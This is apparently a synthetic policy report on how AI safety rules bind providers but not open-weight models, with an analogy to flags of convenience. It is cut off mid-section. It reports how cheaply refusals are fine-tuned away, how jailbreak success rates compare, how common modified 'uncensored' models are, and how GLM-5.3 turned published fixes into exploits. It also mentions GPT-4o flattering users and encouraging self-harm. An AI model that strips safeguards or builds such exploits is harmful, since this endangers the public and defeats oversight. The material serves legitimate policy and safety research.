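# AI safeguards and unregulated open-weight models: evidence from shipping, banking, online pharmacies and other markets

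## Which AI providers the safety rules bind

AI safety rules are laws, official reviews and company commitments that aim to stop AI from causing serious harm, whether through the people who use it or through its own failures. Most of them work through providers, the companies that build AI models and offer them to others. A provider tests its model, trains it to refuse certain requests, watches for misuse and closes the accounts of people who try it. These measures protect the public from people who would do harm only while those people use that provider's model. They can instead use capable models that several developers, many of them Chinese, publish for anyone to download and run without a provider watching.

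Regulators faced this problem long before AI. Shipowners registered vessels in countries with lighter rules, depositors moved money offshore, and patients bought medicines from websites that did not require a prescription. Encryption software and pirated films crossed borders just as easily. When a rule applies to suppliers, it is always uncertain how many customers will switch to suppliers it does not cover.

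Four terms help in comparing these markets. A *compliant provider* is a supplier that is covered by a rule and obeys it. An *outside provider* is a supplier that is not covered by the rule or ignores it. *Displacement* is the movement of users from compliant to outside providers because of a rule. An *enforcement point* is a place, firm or transaction, such as a port or a card payment, where the authorities can apply a rule to people who have not chosen to obey it.

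### Weights, downloads and safeguards

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or *weights*, which determine what output it gives for any input. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model without further contact with the developer.

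The developer of a *closed model* keeps the file containing the model's weights, and users reach the model only through a service run by the developer or a company it licenses. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the file, and anyone can download, run and change it. People often call open-weight models "open source", but this is usually wrong, because most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, and some, like Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictions to the licence. An exemption in European law depends on the difference between open-weight and open-source models.

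Many people use open-weight models through a *host* instead of downloading them. A host is a company that runs models on its own computers and sells access. It can filter requests and ban customers much as a closed provider can, if it wants to or has to.

A *safeguard* is any measure that aims to stop harmful use of a model, and it matters a great deal whether it is built into the model's weights or runs on the provider's service. To build one into the weights, the developer rewards the model during training for refusing, say, to help with a nerve agent. Safeguards on the provider's service are separate programs around the model. One filter checks requests before they reach the model, another checks answers before they reach the user, and a monitor looks for suspicious patterns across an account's history. Staff can then ban the account. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly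 combine these safeguards, though attackers still get past them at a high rate.

When someone downloads a model, the filters, the monitor and the bans stay on the provider's machines. The trained refusals come with the file, but the person they are supposed to restrain now controls it. That person can *fine-tune* the model, which means training it a little further, on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues also list cutting out the code that prevents harmful uses and reversing the developer's earlier safety training as ways to remove safeguards.

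Developers have one stronger option, which is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model has less harmful knowledge to unlock. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this prevents harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, although it may also remove some useful abilities. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it reported that versions it had fine-tuned for harm did not reach its high-capability thresholds. Little is known yet about how well any of this holds up against real attackers.

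A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. The provider of a closed model can fix a dangerous flaw for every user at once. With an open-weight model, sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove the file, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can go on using it and pass it on. The remaining protection is the *capability lag*, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it, which Bengio and colleagues estimate at less than a year.

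### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of the current rules and the only one here with a regulator that can order a model off the market. Its duties for providers of *general-purpose AI models* have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing them on August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

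The bar for being a general-purpose model is low. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines gives an indicative test: more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) of training, and the ability to generate language, images or video. A model of about a billion parameters can meet that. Its provider must then

- keep technical documentation for the authorities,
- give information to companies that build products on the model,
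- have a policy for complying with copyright law, and
- publish a summary of the training data.

None of these is a safeguard against misuse. Safety duties apply only to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed this threshold. It must also test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

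The open-source exemption in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended to July 2026, lifts only the two documentation duties, and only for models under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. Providers of these models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission also reads the exemption as covering only models that are free of charge. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so on paper the developer of a leading open-weight model owes the same safety work as the developer of a closed one.

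The Act's compute threshold may not capture the right models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that training compute is a poor proxy for danger. Its main example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and code because it used more computation on each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect companies to keep their models just below any threshold. They were criticizing an American bill, but their reasoning also applies to the Act. The Act partly addresses the problem by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. However, someone has to notice the model first, and by then people will already have downloaded it if its weights are open.

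A bigger gap for this report concerns people who modify models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. Removing refusals takes far less. MacCarthy (2026) says in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that in some cases it takes minutes. So someone who removes an open-weight model's refusals and posts the result has none of these duties, however many people download it.

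The Act applies even to a developer in Hangzhou or Beijing with no office in Europe. The Commission counts making a model available for download in the EU as placing it on the market, wherever the developer has its seat. A foreign provider must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before doing so. The open-source exemption also removes this duty, again except for models with systemic risk. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) interpret the representative requirement as part of a deliberate attempt to put providers inside and outside the EU on the same footing.

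If the developer ignores these rules, the AI Office has a series of increasingly strong powers, described in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The Office can demand documents, evaluate the model itself (with access to the source code if necessary), and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes.

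Each of these enforcement steps depends on the provider having something to lose in Europe. A company that sells subscriptions there, or hopes to, will probably answer the letter because it has revenue at stake. A company that only releases model weights for download can ignore the letter, and the Commission would then have to collect a fine from a company with no European assets. Even a developer willing to obey a recall order cannot recall copies that other people have already downloaded. The AI Office is also small. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

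Some firms may avoid the safety rules without breaking any law. Yew and colleagues describe how a firm can distance its models from the EU market, or fit itself into an exemption, and so follow the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. They wrote before there was much conduct to observe, so they list what firms could do and give precedents from other fields. They suggest cost as a motive, citing estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models. That amount matters to a start-up but hardly at all to a frontier developer.

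### California and New York

The United States has no comparable federal statute, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that California and New York have passed laws on frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models). California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

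The governor signed its successor, SB 53, a year later, and it took effect in January 2026. SB 53 is mostly about disclosure. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and say how they applied it to each new frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and then amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of early December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone.

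SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes letting others copy and modify a model, and a company like Meta must make the same disclosures however it releases a model. For foreign developers, the revenue test matters more than whether the weights are open. A laboratory that gives its best model away may earn too little to count as a large developer. It would then have lighter duties because of how it does business, without any finding about what its model can do.

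Neither state can do much about a developer that has no business there. SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's authorised representative. The attorney general would have to persuade a court that it has jurisdiction over the company and then collect the penalty abroad, and the penalty would not be large enough to deter a well-funded laboratory. The state laws also may not last in their present form. In June 2026 Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

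### The voluntary federal review

Federal review is voluntary for developers. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), a developer can ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their ability in cyberattack and defence. The order expressly rules out its use as authority for mandatory licensing.

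The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. That distinction comes from the framework that officials wrote to carry it out, which the White House had still not made public on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. People briefed on the framework described it to the press. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it defines a covered model as a closed-source one, excludes open models and specifies that nothing in it restricts open models after release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption more narrowly, as one for open-weight models from US companies. In August, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open-weight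 models.

It makes little difference to Chinese developers whose account of the exemption is right. The review depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill. MacCarthy calls it voluntary in name only, because a company that declines risks export controls or some other intervention. That is plausible for OpenAI or Google, but Moonshot and Alibaba, which make the open-weight models Kimi K3 and Qwen, have much less to gain from taking part. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for their models. The administration has considered measures aimed at American companies that host or buy Chinese models, but these are not part of the review.

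One part of the order, which does not depend on providers, directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. It applies equally to intruders who use a paid account and those who use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, provided the police can find them and a US court can try them.

### How much harm a rule avoids

So in practice the rules bind companies with customers, assets or reputations in the regulator's jurisdiction. The protection this gives depends on what blocked users do next, and a little algebra makes the argument easier to follow.

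Take all the harm that people would do through compliant providers if these had no safeguards, and call it 1. Let *b* be the share of that harm that the safeguards block. Of the blocked users, a share *m* move to an outside provider. There they do harm at a rate *r* relative to what they would have done before: *r* = 0.5 means half as much, *r* = 1 the same. The harm that comes back is then *b* × *m* × *r*, and what the rule really avoids is

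share of harm avoided = *b* − *b m r* = *b*(1 − *m r*).

Two cases with invented numbers show how much the rule's effect depends on *m* and *r*. In the first, the safeguards block 90% of the harm (*b* = 0.9), three in ten blocked users move to the outside model (*m* = 0.3), and those users do half as much harm with it (*r* = 0.5). The rule then avoids 0.9 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.765, or about three quarters of the harm. In the second, compliant providers keep the same safeguards, but the outside model is easy to get and nearly as good, so *m* and *r* are both 0.9. The rule then avoids 0.9 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.171, or about 17% of the harm, which is less than a quarter of what it avoided in the first case.

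In the bad case, reducing the share who move can also raise the result more than improving the safeguards. Perfecting the safeguards (*b* = 1) raises it only from 0.171 to 0.19, while cutting the share who move from 0.9 to 0.6, with the safeguards unchanged, raises it to 0.414.

If *m r* is greater than 1, the rule increases total harm. Since *m* cannot exceed 1, this requires an *r* above 1, meaning that people who move do more harm than they did before. With *m* = 0.9 and *r* = 1.2, the formula gives 0.9 × (1 − 1.08) = −0.072, so total harm rises by about 7%. The capability lag lowers *r*, as do the cost and inconvenience of running a large model. But a model without refusals raises it by helping with everything, as does the absence of anyone monitoring use who might warn a victim or call the police. If nine in ten users move, the rule backfires when they do 1.12 times their former harm.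 If only three in ten move, they would have to do more than 3.3 times their former harm, which seems unlikely.

The measure *m* has to be the share of the blocked harm that moves, not the share of blocked users who move. Bengio and colleagues point out that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the worry is the highly motivated few. Suppose a tenth of the blocked users would have done 80% of the blocked harm, and only they move and go on to do that harm. A head count gives *m* = 0.1, but 80% of the blocked harm has come back, so the true value is 0.8. Most figures on displacement count people or visits, so they can understate *m* in this way.

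The formula also treats the supply of outside providers as fixed, although a rule can change it. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) treat openness as a business decision in which a developer pays a regulatory cost only if its release falls short of the legal definition of "open". A large enough penalty can change what the developer releases, depending on how good its AI model is initially. An exemption for open models could therefore increase the number of downloadable models. This result is theoretical, and it concerns developers' choices rather than users' moves between providers.

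The formula does not count lawful users. A security researcher whose legitimate questions keep hitting a filter may switch to an open-weight model, and so may a small company that finds the identity checks tiresome. Neither would have done any harm, so they appear in neither *b* nor *m*. But they lose the filters and monitoring that had protected them and their own customers, and they take on any flaws in the downloaded model. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make them install it. These risks are additional to anything the formula counts, and they grow as clumsy safeguards drive away more lawful users.

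## Kimi K3 and GLM: safeguards after download

In the summer of 2026, two Chinese companies launched models that came within months of the best American ones. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised to release the weights by July 27. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, published GLM-5.2 in June and launched a stronger successor, GLM-5.3, in August. Government institutes and an American rival have since tested these models, mostly for their ability to break into computers. The results help estimate *r*, the harm that a blocked user does with an outside model relative to the harm the same person would have done before.

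Z.ai is also a developer that a revenue threshold misses. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the company took in $105 million in 2025. That is about a fifth of the revenue at which California's heaviest duties begin, yet the stock market valued Z.ai at about $65 billion in July 2026. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and at that pace it would cross California's threshold in 2028.

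### Which safeguards survive

Trained refusals are the only usual safeguard that always comes with a download, and GLM-5.2's were patchy even before anyone tampered with them. CAISI sent the model 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting past refusals. But CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved building an *exploit*, a program that uses a flaw in other software to take it over or steal data. Nothing in these requests sounded malicious, and GLM-5.2 never refused them.

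Security staff also build exploits to prove that a flaw is real, so a developer can't simply train a model to refuse all such work. The provider of a closed model can allow a doubtful request and then check the account's other activity to judge whether the customer looks like a defender or an attacker, but nobody makes that second check when the model has been downloaded.

Anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), describes simulated tests of several simple techniques for getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards. The least effective worked 64% of the time and the most effective worked every time, while none worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. According to *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about the report by Vonk (2026), permanently removing the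 refusals cost Anthropic about $4,400 in rented computing, and a practised team could do it for about $1,200. The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90% for the original, and did no worse on science questions.

Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers come to distrust open ones. But the government testers at CAISI also warn that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well the safeguards resist clever prompts.

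A developer can publish a filter program alongside a model's weights, but a user who objects to the filter can leave it switched off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) considers publishing filters well worth doing. They help companies that want to protect their own customers.

Once a model has been downloaded, its developer can no longer monitor how it is used. Casper and colleagues describe research on tracing models through marks hidden in the weights and statistical tests of whether one model descends from another. An investigator with a copy of a suspicious model could use these methods to establish where it came from, which would help in enforcing a licence. The methods do not show what someone is doing with a copy on a private machine.

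Bans survive only at hosts, and a customer whose account one host closes can take the same model to another.

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to compare withdrawing a closed model with withdrawing an open-weight one. After an update in April 2025, outside testers found that GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

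A developer can hold a model back only until it releases the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would delay the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Fasano and colleagues nevertheless describe the model as released without meaningful safeguards. Both accounts can be right, because users who download the weights can remove the model's refusals, including any that Z.ai added during the delay.

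### Copies with the refusals already removed

Only one person has to pay the $1,200 or $4,400. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days, according to Vonk, and other users could then download them.

Such copies are now common. In May 2026 WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models whose refusals had been removed by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) looked for models made by any method, using search terms in several languages and checking everything that 15 known prolific producers had published. It found 17,727 candidates on Hugging Face, of which 12,360 repositories (pages that each hold a set of files) remained after a language model removed false positives.

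That total overstates the number of different models. About two thirds of the repositories, 8,164, hold copies compressed to run on weaker machines. Another 3,471 hold original modified models, 547 hold blends of several models, and 178 hold sets of training data. Perhaps more telling, 1,643 applications on GitHub build in such a model, recommend one or use one by default. People who install one of these applications may get a model without refusals even if they never looked for one.

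*Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, tested 20 representative modified models with unsafe requests on subjects such as election disinformation and committing crimes. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Size made little difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as ones with 70 billion.

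However, compliance means only that a model answers, and a small model that answers every question about poisons may get the answers wrong. We also can't tell from a count of files whether the users are novelists or fraudsters. These figures therefore show that a blocked user can easily find an outside model, but they are very little help in estimating how many do.

### Attempts to make safeguards stick

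Because refusals are so easy to remove, researchers have looked for safeguards that stay in the weights. One approach, *unlearning*, trains a finished model to lose particular dangerous knowledge, but so far it has not held up. An update to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed it. The inventors of such defences often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues write that when other teams attack these defences, even the best last only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

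Leaving the dangerous material out of the training data works better. The best-known demonstration is *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by O'Brien and colleagues, which filtered out material related to biological threats. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The resulting model knew much less about biological threats and withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but the filter also removed many harmless documents.

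Other teams have had mixed results with filtering. Casper and colleagues cite a second success with biological risk, but also an OpenAI test in which filtering failed on gpt-oss. The details of the filter and its target both seem to matter a good deal. Filtering has worked for whole fields of science but failed for narrow topics and for simple tendencies such as offensive language.

The filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer questions about biological threats when the user supplied a textbook or paper that contained the answer. Casper and colleagues also estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so this is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Finding suitable training data might be harder for an attacker, but nobody knows how much harder.

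Filtering training data looks less promising for hacking than for biology. An attacker needs much the same knowledge as a defender or a good programmer, and Casper and colleagues leave open whether a filter can separate them. A filter may also fail to prevent skills that a model learns later. GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and Z.ai credits all of the improvement to later training, much of it trial and error in artificial environments. If that is right, GLM-5.3 got its extra skill at building exploits from practice, and filtering the original training text would not have prevented it.

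A developer could instead publish only part of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, so nobody could run the full model without the developer's help. Casper and colleagues see this as a possible trial stage before a full release. The traffic between the two parts slows the model down, and attackers might reconstruct the missing part.

Very few developers report how well their safeguards resist tampering. As far as Casper and colleagues know, OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are the only such tests published for a leading open-weight model before its release.

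### The capability lag in mid-2026

If safeguards do not last, the main protection left is the capability lag, meaning how far open-weight models trail the frontier. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put this lag at 4 to 7 months for hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

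The institute used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. A technically minded beginner could manage the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 normally need an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models four months older at every level of difficulty.

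The other was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 computers. To take it over, a model must complete 32 steps in sequence, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). GLM-5.2 matched the progress of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. The lag was longer here, but UK AISI puts less weight on this result because it is based on fewer tests. The institute also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long task.

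The open-weight models were much cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro from DeepSeek, the company whose model was reportedly used in the attacks on South Korean banks that autumn. Because DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5, a fairer comparison uses only the tasks that both it and Opus 4.5 always solved. On these, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, nearly 45 times as much.

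The study probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly, because UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them. But the simulated network had no defenders, and clumsy moves set off no alarms, so success there doesn't mean success against a well-run company. The results also cover only hacking, not other areas such as biology. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen, and it warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

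Kimi K3 had not done so by late July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes, found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the leading closed models. On the simulated network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed all 32 steps in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

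The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, which would let an attacker take over the target. The most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 tried every task and its safeguards never stopped it, so its failures reflect a lack of skill. But the institutes ran only a few tests, and Kimi K3's overall score is based on ExploitBench alone.

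In UK AISI and CAISI's joint test, and in CAISI's measurements of GLM-5.2's capabilities, the closed American models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off. The public doesn't get that version, so the scores understate the advantage that an open-weight model gives someone whom the filters would have stopped. This is still the right comparison for estimating *r*, because *r* is defined against what people would have done with an unguarded closed model.

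CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 also shows how much the lag depends on the choice of test. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a public test of school competition mathematics, and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On CAISI's own private test of translating programs from one computer language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Developers may have trained on published questions, deliberately or not, and nearly every current model does well on the easier ones. A lag calculated from public tests alone would probably be too short.

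### GLM-5.3 beside Mythos Preview

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 made the jump that Kimi K3 had missed a few weeks earlier. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report as part of a dispute over American companies' use of Chinese models. It states that GLM-5.3, Zhipu's newest open-weight model, could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The comparison comes from Anthropic's own report.

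Vonk reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3's success rate was 4% and Mythos Preview's was 6%, while the earlier GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be chance. In a separate trial, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

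CAISI was more reserved in its September assessment, calling GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking but putting it about four months behind the best American models. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench and 9.4% on a second test, while the best American results were 100% and 44.4%. CAISI and Anthropic scored attempts differently, so their percentages can't be compared. Both assessments can still be right, because Mythos Preview was the best American model four months before GLM-5.3 launched in August.

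Other testers found a larger gap. Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, combined many tests into one index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The security firm Irregular reported in October that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of the firm's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the firm's best result so far from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

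| Open-weight model | Tester and measure | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI, narrow hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, hacking, as Vonk reports | about 4 months |
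| GLM-5.3 | Barry, hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

The range of 4 to 7 months has held across different testers and two generations of GLM, so it is probably about right for hacking in 2026. It also means *r* depends on the attack. For harm that takes no more skill than Claude Opus 4.6 had in February 2026, GLM-5.2 was nearly a full substitute by June, and *r* was close to 1. For an attack that needs a complete exploit against a modern browser, *r* was near zero while Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model and rose sharply when Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

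UK AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, and defenders used it. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. Fasano and colleagues say those organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

However, finding a flaw protects users only once the fix reaches their computers, so preparation time is worth most where updates arrive quickly. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases. About $1,000 of computing was enough for an attack that could read the files of anyone who opened a web page. The head start may therefore create some risk of its own, because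 the more flaws defenders fix in a hurry, the more published fixes there are for someone with an open-weight model to study.

### Who can run the largest models

To run a model after downloading its weights, a user needs chips with enough memory to hold them. A parameter stored at 8 bits takes up one byte, so the 700 billion parameters of GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 need about 700 gigabytes. Data centres run such models on specialized chips called *accelerators*, and either model would need at least four with 192 gigabytes of memory each.

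Now take a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many, and suppose that its developer stores them less precisely, at 4 bits (half a byte) each:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

1,400 gigabytes ÷ 192 gigabytes ≈ 7.3, so at least eight accelerators

Eight accelerators have 1,536 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 136 gigabytes for everything else they must store, chiefly the text they are processing. Serving many people at once takes more memory.

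Few people own such machines, but anyone with money can rent them. Anthropic's bill for removing GLM-5.3's refusals works out to $2 an hour per accelerator. At that rate, eight accelerators cost $16 an hour, or about $11,500 for a month of continuous use, which a criminal group could easily afford but a curious teenager probably couldn't.

For most users a host is far cheaper, because it keeps its accelerators busy with many customers and charges each only for what they use. A full run on the simulated network with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19 through a host, which would rent eight accelerators for less than five minutes. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, points out that the host is often the laboratory that made the model. In another trial Vonk describes, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, which would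 have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Someone who bought that run from Z.ai would be running it on Z.ai's computers, where the company could see it and choose to stop it.

Small models don't need a hosting company. A model with 14 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 7 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop, where nobody else has any record of what it does. More than half of the modified models in Sokhansanj's survey came in a format designed for consumer hardware. The models whose hacking skills worried the testing institutes are about 50 times the size of that laptop model, but a narrow job may not need a large model. CTC Sentinel notes that a small specialized model routinely beats a large general one within its own field. Developers also use large models to train small ones that keep much of their ability, so some tasks that need a data centre today will later run on home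 computers.

Determined users can run even the largest models without going through a company that sells access to them. For its own tests, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers, without using Z.ai or any other such company. A cloud company that rents out bare machines knows who is paying but may not know which model the customer is running, let alone whether someone has removed its refusals. Enforcement after a download therefore depends on users needing someone else's computers, and on the owner checking what runs on them.

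## Ships under flags of convenience

The owner of a merchant ship that trades abroad can usually choose which country to register it in, and the ship sails under that country's flag. This country, the *flag state*, has to enforce the rules on safety, pollution and working conditions on board, wherever the ship goes. A *flag of convenience* is the flag of a country that the owner has little connection with and picked because it is cheaper or less strict. Countries that accept foreign-owned ships with few conditions run *open registries*.

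### Choosing a flag

Shipowners compare registries on fees, taxes, whether the crew can come from any country, and how closely the registry will check the ship. Switching is mostly paperwork, and the ship never has to visit the country whose flag it flies. Registries therefore compete for owners much as financial havens compete for deposits, and they can lose customers by being strict. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell points out in *Regime Design Matters* (1994) that a flag state that prosecutes polluters vigorously can expect owners to take their ships, and their large registration fees, to a less scrupulous competitor. The flag state may also be unable to prosecute, because its ships may rarely enter its ports.

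Open registries now hold most of the world's shipping. At the start of 2026, the largest registers were Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. A summary of UNCTAD's figures for January 2025, *UNCTAD: The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World*, gives Liberia 17.4% of world carrying capacity, Panama 15.2% and the three together 46.5%. None of the three is a major shipowning country. Owners in Greece, China and Japan have the largest fleets, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, while about 5,400 fly Liberia's, as the shipping institute ISL reports in *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

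The law of the sea gives the flag state most of the responsibility for policing these ships. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, agreed in 1982, requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but doesn't define one. It also requires the flag state to effectively control administrative, technical and social matters on board. A country that thinks a flag state is neglecting these duties can report the facts to that state, which must then investigate. On the high seas, with a few exceptions, only the flag state has jurisdiction over the ship. Enforcement therefore depends largely on a government that earns money from the ship's owner and whose ports the ship may never visit.

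### Inspection in port

A cargo ship has to enter ports to earn money, and while there it is subject to the host country's law. *Port state control* is the inspection of foreign ships by the country they are visiting. In 1982 the maritime authorities of fourteen European states signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) and promised to inspect a quarter of the ships entering their ports each year. The group now has 28 members, including Canada, although it suspended Russia in May 2022. Acting together matters because a port with strict inspections may lose ships to a more lenient neighbour.

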